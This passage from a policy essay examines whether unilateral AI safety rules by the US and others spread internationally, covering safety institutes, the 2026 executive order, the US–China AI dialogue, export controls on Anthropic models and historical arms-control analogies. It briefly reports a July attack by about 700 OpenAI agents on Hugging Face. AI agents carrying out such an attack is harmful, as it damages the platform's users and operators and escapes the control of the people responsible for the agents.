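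Neither institute could compel a company to hand over a model. The British institute grew out of a taskforce with £100 million in initial funding and relied on companies to give it access. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let its staff test major models before and after release.

Japan set up an AI safety institute in February 2024 and Singapore in May, followed by Canada and South Korea that November. Officials from nine countries and the EU then met in San Francisco to launch an international network of these institutes, with the United States as its first chair. The governments that followed were almost certainly imitating Britain and the United States, since their institutes had nearly identical names and were set up in quick succession. Britain's influence is harder to separate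 from that of the United States, but Britain moved first and, like the United States, had no AI law.

An institute is easy to copy because it costs little and restrains nobody. It gives ministers expert advice and companies a government partner that cannot fine them. The institutes are therefore evidence against the strong claim taken literally, but they provide little evidence about whether a state without rules could persuade others to accept limits.

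### What survived the revocation

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. The timing weakens the before-and-after comparison. Governments that lost interest in safety that winter may have done so because they were worried about DeepSeek and their own industries, regardless of US policy.

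The next summit took place in Paris three weeks later. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government objected instead that the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not adequately address national security. France had broadened the agenda beyond safety before Trump took office, so he did not cause that change.

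The table compares six efforts before and after the revocation.

| Effort | Before January 2025 | Afterwards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | Bletchley and Seoul, mainly about safety | Paris in 2025 without an American signature; New Delhi in 2026 with one | Continued, with less attention to safety |
| Network of institutes | Ten members and an American chair | New name without the word "safety"; Britain coordinates | Continued |
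| G7 code | Agreed in October 2023 | About 20 organisations published reports on how they follow it | Continued and grew |
| International AI Safety Report, a scientific review commissioned at Bletchley | Interim edition | Full editions in 2025 and 2026; the United States did not endorse the second | Continued |
| Official US–China AI talks | One round, in May 2024 | No further round until September 2026 | Stopped, then resumed |
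| British law on the most powerful models | Announced in July 2024 | Government has not introduced a bill | Stalled |

Most of the shared work continued because other governments valued it and could do it without American leadership. Britain took over coordinating the network, and the OECD collected the companies' reports on the G7 code. Australia announced its own institute in November 2025, ten months after the revocation. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and stayed in the network.

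The United States and more than 80 other countries and organisations signed a declaration at the New Delhi summit, the latest in the series. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the same meeting that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take both positions because the declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading the benefits of AI.

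The British bill is the foreign law most likely to have been held back by the American reversal. In February 2025 the *Guardian* reported that ministers had delayed it partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, and that they feared strict rules would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. If that account is right, American policy after the reversal did more to discourage foreign legislation than Biden's order had done to encourage it. That influence would have come from bargaining power, since ministers were worried about investment and relations with Washington, not about whether the Americans were sincere.

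### State laws

The United States has no federal law on frontier models, so its binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and to report serious incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, but within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

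California's law matters more than an ordinary state law because most of the leading developers have their headquarters there. It gives foreign governments a text to borrow from and makes the companies' safety policies public. It is less useful as a sign of what the United States will do, because California cannot make a treaty with China and Congress or a judge may invalidate state AI laws. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

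### The federal order of June 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, led the Trump administration to revisit rules for frontier AI. Anthropic limited the model's release in April 2026 because it could find and exploit security flaws in software. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Officials briefed the leading companies on a possible executive order, an early draft of which would have required testing before release.

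By late May the White House had a voluntary version ready and had invited executives to watch Trump sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an overnight campaign against it by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something only "doomers" wanted. Trump called off the ceremony, saying "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead, according to CBS News' *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*. Opponents of going first make the same argument, and here it held up even a voluntary measure for about two weeks.

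Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the draft had given the government up to 90 days to examine a model before release, and that the final text cut this to 30. The order instructs federal agencies, but companies can choose whether to take part in the four-step process.

1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
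2. The NSA uses the results to decide which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".
3. A developer that wants to take part works with the government to find out whether a model it is building qualifies. If so, it gives the agencies access for up to 30 days before the wider release.
4. The developer and the agencies choose trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

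The Treasury also runs a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate on finding software flaws and distributing fixes. Nothing in the text may be read as creating a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

Companies may feel less free to refuse than this suggests. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* notes that participation could be an unofficial requirement for firms with government contracts. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies that quarrel with the administration. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued to overturn the decision.

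The order has serious limits as an example for other countries. The test covers cyberattacks but not the other dangers that most safety standards address, such as help with making a pathogen. The test is classified, so a foreign government cannot copy it or judge how demanding it is. Biden's order also kept test results confidential, but its threshold and reporting duties were public.

Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord is easier for outsiders to read. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

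In 2023, voluntary promises that companies made at the White House were reflected in a G7 code only 14 weeks later. The accord could spread the same way if American diplomats promoted it, since its outside audits go further than anything the companies promised Biden. Trump has given the diplomats little encouragement. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

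### The dialogue with China

The United States and China held their first official AI talks while Biden's order was in force. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023, two weeks after the order, to hold the talks, and the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. They did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

Trump and Xi discussed a new AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first round of the AI dialogue and said they had taken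 place within the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, but they used different names for the subject. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, gives the White House's name for the dialogue as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, refers to a dialogue on artificial intelligence and its "risks and benefits". The difference may only reflect Trump's preferred wording, but the two sides would need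 a common definition before they could agree on any limits.

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share ways of keeping human judgement in command of the technology and methods of testing models. He said the dialogue was partly intended to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

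Trump and Xi added little to this in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they both favored "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what the minimum was, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, states that both governments had by then confirmed the next round for 27 November and that their teams had been working on the agenda and the list of participants. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as upcoming on 24 November. The exchange of testing methods is therefore an American expectation so far, and the two sides are not known to have carried it out.

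### American rules or shared alarm?

The timing rules out some explanations. Trump and Xi discussed the dialogue in mid-May, more than two weeks before the June order and shortly before Trump rejected a similar text. The White House Accord came four days after the September summit. California's law was already in force, but no Chinese official is known to have cited it as a reason for talking.

The two attempts at dialogue are also evidence against the idea that federal rules made the difference. Biden got one unproductive round while a binding reporting duty was in force, and Trump got a continuing dialogue with an incident channel after revoking that duty. Between the two attempts, the models had changed far more than Chinese opinion of American regulation had. In 2024 the delegations discussed dangers that experts predicted, but by September 2026 they could point to actual attacks.

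Lim and Kok connect the growing calls for common safety standards to these incidents, above all the July attack by about 700 OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told them that the notification system required the two sides only to recognise that both were vulnerable, not to trust each other first. Their distrust was plain on 8 September, when three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through "malicious campaigns", probably with their government's knowledge. China called the charge groundless but went ahead with the talks twelve days after the accusation.

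Shared alarm is only part of the explanation. The leaders raised the idea of a dialogue after the Mythos announcement but two months before the Hugging Face attack. They were also due to meet four times in 2026 and were trying to preserve a trade truce, so both had a reason to produce agreements that required little of them. Holding the AI talks within the trade consultations suggests that they saw AI partly as one more item in their relationship.

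The United States does not seem to have gained China's cooperation by offering it technology in return. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, AsiaOne reported. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules, but at the summit Xi still called for closer coordination on AI safety.

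The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank, has called on American companies to disclose their risks first. The social media account linked to state media similarly called for proof that safety rules worked on those companies. These demands did not keep Beijing out of the dialogue, but they may matter more if the talks turn to limits on developers, because an American delegation could then cite state laws and voluntary promises but no federal requirement.

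American domestic policy has probably helped in a more practical way, by giving the delegation something to discuss. A government can exchange testing methods only if it has people who test models. The institute that Biden created and Trump renamed employs such people, and the June order directed other agencies to work on measuring cyberattack capabilities. The order also put the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse for software flaws, and Treasury Secretary Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. This doesn't show that American rules changed a Chinese decision, but without them the United States would have had little practice to exchange.

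Domestic rules could matter even more for the incident channel. Washington cannot warn Beijing about an accident it doesn't know about, and no federal AI law requires developers to report one. A company in California reports to the state and may have 15 days to do so, which is far too long if its agents are out of control in a Chinese network. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were missing from the plan. He also questioned whether the two governments would use the channel effectively. Direct lines between them have failed before. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Requiring developers to report accidents quickly would let the United States keep a promise it has already made, whatever the effect on its reputation.

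### AI safety in parallel

In July 2026, before the dialogue's first round, Sheehan proposed "AI safety in parallel", a way for the two countries to cooperate without either going first. Each government would act for its own security, as he expects it to do anyway, and the two would exchange information that helps both reduce the risks. He thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now and treats them as a bonus.

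Sheehan argues that because nobody yet knows how to keep very powerful AI safe, it matters less whether the United States and China follow the same rule than whether both learn to build safer systems. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, and China has more experience running a regulatory system. Sheehan doesn't want the United States to copy that system, much of which conflicts with free speech, but he thinks Americans could learn from how it works.

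Sharing tests is risky because knowing how to detect a dangerous ability can help someone create it. Sheehan would weigh how much each technique improves a model's safety against how much it adds to the model's capabilities. By that measure, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. If a technical exchange seemed too dangerous, officials could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

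He also sees value in each side knowing what the other does. Leaders who hear nothing about a rival's precautions will assume it has none and feel pressure to race. Talks can correct this without either side taking promises on faith. When Chinese officials say they are testing for a particular danger, American specialists can ask detailed questions and often tell whether anyone has thought hard about it. Sheehan distinguishes confidence that the other side understands a danger from trust in its intentions. He admits that this understanding does not guarantee action, and that the whole approach might not be enough.

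Under Sheehan's approach, an American safety law would be worth having for its own sake, and it would also produce the tests, incident reports and experienced officials that make an exchange with China useful. This differs from the use most advocates have in mind for domestic rules, because the law would not be a sacrifice meant to impress Beijing or a concession to trade away. An opponent such as Guthrie could accept much of this, since it does not rely on China limiting itself in return.

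Parallel action works best where a careless country mainly hurts itself. A government has strong reason to stop its own models from attacking its own hospitals. It has less reason to hold back a model that would give it a military advantage while creating a small risk for the whole world, so an agreement would be most useful there. Parallel action would also do little if one side treated its rival's precautions as an opportunity to get ahead.

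The first two rounds of the dialogue can test only part of Sheehan's argument. If Chinese developers adopted an American test, or American developers a Chinese one, after officials had discussed it, the exchange would have improved safety without a bargain. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before releasing a system.

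## What the cases share, and what changes when few states hold the capability

The table applies the five questions to each of the eight cases. The judgements about cost and evidence are rough, and several cases contain more than one episode.

| Case | What the state adopted, and the cost | Who moved afterwards | Evidence that the adoption moved them | Conduct of rival capability holders | Other explanations |
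|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear inspection, 1967 | Inspection of American civil plants; small cost | Canada and West Germany softened in 1967; West Germany ratified in 1975 | Strong: Canada's condition and Brandt's letter | Soviet Union opened no plants until 1985 | Euratom's terms, fuel supplies, security promises |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | End of the American weapons programme; fairly small cost | Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971 | Moderate: an American official's inference | Soviet Union signed and secretly expanded its programme | Détente, no inspections |
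| Nuclear cuts and test pause | Deep cuts, no American tests after 1992; moderate cost | Gorbachev answered the 1991 cuts in eight days; France and China ended tests in 1996 | Strong for 1991, weak otherwise | Most stopped testing once they had the data they wanted | End of the Cold War, monitoring |
| Laboratory safety | Conditions on American research grants; moderate cost | Britain, West Germany and Japan in the 1970s; Britain again in 2024 | Moderate: similar texts, personal contacts | Laboratories followed containment rules; large Chinese firms screen DNA orders voluntarily | Self-protection, shared alarm |
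| Anti-satellite tests and military AI | A pledge and a review policy; very small cost | 37 other states made the pledge; 57 endorsed the declaration | Strong for some pledges | China and Russia joined neither | Russia's 2021 test; most had nothing to give up |
| EU AI Act | Binding law; cost falls largely on foreign developers | Brazil, Vietnam and South Korea borrowed parts | Strong for Brazil's draft | American firms comply in Europe; Washington objects | Market access, need for a ready text |
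| Chinese AI rules | Binding rules, mostly on content; real cost to firms | 37 states signed up to China's AI organisation | None known | United States stayed out | Finance, technology, diplomacy |
| American frontier AI rules | Reporting duty, later revoked; small cost | Safety institutes in several countries; talks with China | Moderate for a South Korean threshold | China talks but has accepted no known limit on its developers | Shared alarm, summit diplomacy |

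### Patterns and exceptions

In almost every case, the state that went first gave up little. Johnson kept his weapons plants, Nixon had nuclear weapons to fall back on, and Harris renounced a kind of test that the United States had not carried out since 2008. In the main exceptions, American companies bore the losses. Nuclear exporters lost orders after 1978, and firms that could no longer pay bribes abroad lost contracts after 1977. Foreign competitors took 14 years to accept similar export rules and 20 years to accept similar bribery rules. These cases don't show how a rival would respond if a government made a prompt and painful sacrifice, because no government clearly made one.

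The best evidence of influence comes from disputes in which another government had said what it wanted. Canada wanted the United States to accept inspection, a Soviet delegate hinted that American ratification of the Geneva Protocol would help, and negotiators on chemical weapons objected to Washington's plan to keep 2% of its stockpile. Each time, an American concession or promise dealt with the complaint and the talks advanced. Washington had no similar way to settle vaguer complaints, such as the demand for more disarmament.

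Governments also borrowed rules that others had already written. They needed a usable text, but they didn't have to believe anything about the state that wrote it. West Germany took much of the American text on recombinant DNA, Brazil used an early European draft, and South Korea used an American computing threshold after Washington had dropped it.

Rival states that held a capability seldom accepted a limit they disliked. They complied best where others could detect violations. A network of sensors detects nuclear explosions, and inspectors counted Russia's declared chemical weapons as they were destroyed. But nobody had a right to visit the laboratories where the Soviet Union made anthrax.

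Some states had influence without adopting anything first. Britain and the United States had no AI law when other governments copied their safety institutes, and American guidance on DNA screening shaped a British text even though it bound no American company. Those measures were voluntary, so the nuclear suppliers' rule of 1992 is a stronger counterexample, because it imposed a condition on buyers that the United States had never fully met itself. If British ministers did delay their AI bill to stay in line with Trump, then refusing to regulate can also give a state influence.

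### How far eight cases can be trusted

Eight cases are very few. If they were a random sample and three counted as successes, the true success rate could still plausibly be anywhere between about 9% and 76%.

The cases are not a random sample. Seven of them became well known because a government did something conspicuous, and a pledge that everyone ignored would probably have left too few records to study. The cases also overlap. Two involve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the American and Chinese AI cases include the same talks.

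The United States went first in six of the eight cases. Other governments listen to it because of its market, its army and its alliances, so Canada or Kenya may not be able to repeat the success of an American example. The evidence is also more complete for the United States. Historians can read what Johnson's officials wrote in 1967, but Soviet files on biological weapons remain closed and nobody outside Beijing has seen the papers behind China's decision to open AI talks. The lack of evidence that American rules moved China is therefore a weaker sign that they had no effect than a similar gap in the 1967 records would be.

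### Who builds frontier AI

The most capable models come from a few American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies are behind them but lead in open-weight models. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in late September 2026 with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight model, just ahead of two other Chinese models.

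That gap is difficult to measure in months. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) cites an older estimate that open models trail closed ones by five to twelve months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, put the average at about three months in late 2025. A government that restricts a closed model may therefore have about three months to a year before people can download something similar.

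Even fewer companies can make the chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the processors that developers use to train frontier models. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands can build. South Korea was expected to supply over 60% of the world's memory chips in 2025, according to Tran. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers they could identify, and China had 15%. Their data covered only 10–20% of the world total.

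The United States thus leads in models and computing power but depends on factories and machines abroad. Ballesteros, in *Keeping Europe’s Technological Choices Open*, uses this point to argue that Europe should seek enough leverage to make dependence mutual, since no country can do without the others. Europe is far from having that leverage. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, report that the European Commission acknowledged in an action plan of 7 July 2026 that companies outside the EU develop most frontier capabilities.

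### Three theories about dominant states

Political scientists had studied how a few powerful states set rules for everyone long before frontier AI existed. Daniel Drezner gave the boldest account in his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global*. He summarised it in Cato Unbound (2007), calling an agreement among the great powers "a necessary and sufficient condition for effective global governance" on any issue that crosses borders. He measured power by market size, which at the time made the United States and the European Union the great powers, together buying 41% of the world's imports. Exporters elsewhere had to meet US and EU standards, while the US and EU could ignore other states' standards.

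Drezner expected four outcomes, depending on who agreed with whom. If the great powers agreed and other states had no strong objection, everyone would adopt the same standard. If the great powers agreed but many others objected, a club of like-minded states would enforce the standard on the rest. If the great powers disagreed and each had supporters, rival standards would compete, as happened with genetically modified crops. If nearly everybody disagreed, governments would sign "sham standards" and not enforce them. The UN resolutions on AI look rather like sham standards, since both the United States and China supported them and they restrain neither country.

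Ann Florini, a specialist in global governance, replied in the same *Cato Unbound* debate that Drezner's account started too late, when states already knew what they wanted. She argued that activists and companies help shape what states want. In her example, companies put intellectual property on the agenda, but small states and campaigners eventually shaped the policy, according to *Cato Unbound*'s summary. In *Transnational Activists, Democracy Deficits, and the Tragedy of the Institutional Commons* (2007), Drezner conceded that civil society would try to stand in for the great powers, but he expected it to do so badly. He quoted a warning that companies choose the voluntary codes that suit them. xAI did something similar in 2025 when it signed one chapter of the European Code and rejected the others.

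It is also unclear which states would count as Drezner's great powers in AI. The EU qualifies by market size but has little of the technology. China has the technology and a large market that American developers mostly cannot enter. If capability is the right measure, the agreement that matters is between the United States and China, and the EU is left out of it despite its large market.

In *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), Beth Simmons draws a less sweeping conclusion from financial regulation, where the United States and Britain were dominant. She argues that how a new rule spreads from the leading financial centres depends on whether other countries gain by copying it and whether the leading centres suffer if they don't. Investors have more trust in banks that meet a respected standard for the capital they hold, so that standard spreads largely through market pressure.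 But a small financial centre can earn money by accepting dirty cash while other countries bear the harm, so the dominant states have to apply political pressure to spread rules against money laundering.

*Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020) later found the first process at work in poorer countries, where banks and regulators adopt international standards partly to look good to foreign investors and regulators. AI safety includes both kinds of rule. A hospital may prefer a model that has passed a respected test, which gives developers everywhere a reason to have their models tested. But a developer that doesn't check whether its model would help someone make biological weapons saves money and exposes the whole world to the risk. By Simmons's reasoning, Washington could not count on the market to spread a rule requiring that check.

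In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber explained why states sometimes join arrangements that make them worse off. He argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can proceed without the others and thereby remove the status quo the others preferred. One of his cases is Mexico, which sought to join the United States and Canada after they made a free trade agreement. As a hypothetical example, suppose a state gets 5 when nobody has an agreement. Once two powerful states make one, the outsider gets 1 if it stays out and 3 if it joins. It joins, and an observer who sees only the signature might think it had been persuaded.

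None of these theories depends on other states admiring or even believing the leader, but they do leave a role for domestic rules. Changing a domestic rule is difficult, so a powerful state usually asks others to adopt the one it already has. Its power then determines whether they agree.

### An American order that reached users everywhere

A government whose companies serve the world can change what foreigners use without consulting any other government. The United States did this in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order on 12 June to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed, and only selected customers could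 use it.

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a particular company that it needs an export licence. An American official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the use of export controls on models, and on access to them, unprecedented.

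The United States ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers, Americans included. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that the company did this instead of trying to separate users by nationality. Reports that the United States had cut off foreigners were therefore accurate about the order but understated its effect.

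Anthropic is a good source on what it did, but a weaker one on whether the government had a case. The company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It said the letter gave no details, the evidence it had received was only verbal, and other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a workaround. The government has not published its technical evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

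The department eased some restrictions on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to deal with security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Also in June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request.

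For 18 days, a letter to one company determined what people in other countries could use, because customers use these models on computers that the developer controls. The letter would not have affected someone running a downloaded Chinese model in Lagos. An American law requiring tests or safeguards before release would reach foreign users as the letter did, and they would get a better-tested product whether or not their governments had asked for one.

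The order did not create a norm, because it set no public standard that another government could copy. Anthropic objected that the power to block unsafe models should rest on a fair and transparent process set by statute. The order may not have been aimed at foreigners, either. Ballesteros mentions reporting that the restriction on foreign nationals was just a quick legal way to force a wider pause.

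European officials took it as a warning about dependence. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Euronews that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" (*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). He also saw another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collected advice from researchers who disagreed about how to do so. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wanted joint European investment like that behind Airbus. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought that Europe could not compete with such AI models and should secure access through contracts backed by credible trade threats.

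Both proposals would make Europe harder to cut off. A supplier that uses its control too often gives customers a reason to buy elsewhere, as American and Canadian nuclear exporters found when India and Argentina turned to other sellers.

### Rules made by states without a frontier developer

A state with no frontier developer can ban a dangerous model at home, but a company abroad can still build it. If the model helps somebody design a pathogen or attack a power grid, the ban does little to protect the state's citizens. To change how the model is built, the state needs something the developer wants.

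One source of influence is a large customer base. The EU has enough customers to make OpenAI and Google answer its questions, which is the basis of the Brussels effect. If a country of five million people made the same demands, the companies might leave it out of their next release. Small countries could pool their markets, which is part of what the EU did for its smaller members.

Controlling an input could have more effect, since nobody can train a frontier model without chips. The Netherlands could in principle sell ASML's machines only to chipmakers whose customers accept safety tests, and South Korea could do the same with memory chips. Neither is known to have tried. The Netherlands has restricted sales of the machines to China, but for military reasons and after years of American pressure.

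South Korea's experience suggests that a supplier might hesitate because it can control one essential input and still depend on a rival or an ally for another. More than half of South Korea's semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, and Samsung and SK Hynix run large factories there that need American equipment. When the United States tightened its export controls in 2022 and 2023, South Korea had to ask for exemptions to keep those factories supplied. It got them, which Tran takes as evidence of bargaining power, but in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might revoke them.

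### Promises by a state that may soon be much stronger

When few states hold the capability, a leading state has more reach, but its promises can be harder to believe. Patell and Guest study the extreme case, in which American AI might threaten other states' survival, and identify two obstacles to reassuring those states.

The *power-shift problem* is that evidence about a state today may not apply once the state is far stronger. A government that keeps its word because it needs trading partners may stop needing them. A fine that hurts now may be trivial after AI has multiplied the country's wealth.

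The *type-shift problem* is that a state's intentions, which theorists call its "type", can change. A new president may have different aims, and a sitting president's aims may change once domination looks possible.

The invented signalling example shows how much damage the first problem can do. In that example, the treaty was worth 5 to the leader. A sincere leader lost 2 by adopting the rule and an insincere one lost 6, so only sincere leaders adopted it. Now suppose that an insincere leader will soon be able to dominate its rival if it keeps the rival waiting. Feigned restraint is then worth 20 to that leader instead of 5.

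Sincere leader: 5 − 2 = 3

Insincere leader: 20 − 6 = 14

Sincere and insincere leaders both adopt the rule, so the other state learns nothing from the adoption and still thinks the leader is 40% likely to be sincere. It would join only if it thought the likelihood was more than 60%, so it stays out.

A more expensive rule would not help if it cost sincere and insincere leaders the same amount. A sincere leader will pay up to 5 and an insincere one up to 20, so any cost high enough to deter the insincere leader also deters the sincere one. Patell and Guest prove a similar result for sunk costs in their model.

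A penalty for breaking the promise works differently because it gives even an insincere leader a reason to keep it. Suppose the leader deposits 25 with a third party, which returns it only if the leader keeps its word. A sincere leader gets the full deposit back, and an insincere one also keeps its word because cheating would gain it 20 but lose it 25. The other state can then join without knowing which kind of leader it faces. In Patell and Guest's model, this happens whenever the penalty is at least as large as the gain from cheating.

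It is hard to find a penalty that stays large. If the leader's economy grew tenfold, losing 25 might hurt it no more than losing 2.5 does today, and the leader would then cheat. Someone would also have to hold the deposit and refuse to return it to the most powerful state in the world.

The type-shift problem further reduces the other state's confidence in a promise. If that state is certain the current leader is sincere but sees an even chance that an insincere one will be in charge when the new capability arrives, its confidence in the promise is 50%, below the 60% it needs. A deposit helps because a successor who cheats would also lose it, whereas a leader's speeches or good reputation may no longer reassure the other state once that leader leaves office.

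Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how their models should behave, though training does not reliably make a model follow them. Penalties could also start automatically. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, one participant's complaint could bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September.

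Rivals would also need to believe that the models they know about lack the dangerous abilities and that no secret models exist, both of which are hard to check. A domestic safety law could help with both if it gave outside evaluators access and recorded every large training run, and if foreigners could see some of the results. If the reports went only to American officials, the law would do little to convince Beijing. Rules that bind companies might matter more there than Americans expect, because Chinese military researchers have treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private lab, as part of American state power.

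This is a worst case, and Patell and Guest doubt that the real situation will be so extreme. They think it is unclear whether AI can give any state such an advantage. A rival that is unsure about this, or that expects to catch up, needs less reassurance, perhaps only enough to keep it from attacking first. A rival that joins a treaty on testing models for cyberattacks also risks much less than its survival.

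An expected shift in power also affects bargaining. McBride and Thierer, who oppose binding the United States, say that the cost of training advanced models, which keeps most countries out, is changing rapidly. If the American lead is going to shrink, American restraint will be worth less to other states later, so Washington could ask for more in return now.

### Middle powers as brokers

States without a frontier developer may still influence the rules by working between those that have one. Tran calls South Korea, Singapore and India "technological swing states", meaning that they have real technical capacity and close ties to both the United States and China. Tran argues that governments rely on audits and certificates because AI systems are hard to understand from the inside, and that this reliance gives influence to countries that others trust to design or issue these audits and certificates.

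The three countries use different methods. South Korea keeps both powers interested by putting off a final choice between them. Singapore cooperates with each power on selected subjects and writes frameworks that companies can use under several legal systems. India tries to change what the discussion is about. When it led the G20 in 2023, it moved attention from precaution towards development and inclusion.

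Singapore is the best example of a domestic standard spreading this way. It published a voluntary AI governance framework in 2019, and ASEAN's 2024 guide follows it closely. In 2025 Singapore also brought researchers from the United States and China together to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Singapore had no frontier model to withhold, so its influence came from its competence and from being acceptable to both countries.

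India's results are more ambiguous. Tran wrote before the 2026 New Delhi summit, where the United States signed the declaration after refusing to sign the previous one in Paris. The American signature fits the idea of India as a broker, although India seems to have got it by asking for little.

Tran's case studies are interpretive and, as Tran acknowledges, do not establish that these strategies caused the outcomes. South Korea's exemptions also concern its own factories and are weak evidence about norms. A broker could be most useful by inspecting models or data centres for two powers that will not let each other do so. No middle power has yet done this for frontier AI.

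### A treaty without the largest military powers

The 1997 landmine treaty is the strongest historical counterexample to Drezner's view that nothing works without the great powers. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines. Belgium had passed the first national ban in 1995, and Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the usual UN forum, where any member could block a text. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join the treaty.

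More than 160 states eventually joined the Mine Ban Treaty, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The norm also seems to have affected at least one state that did not join, the United States. It is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once since the 1991 Gulf War, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002, although it agreed in 2024 to supply some to Ukraine.

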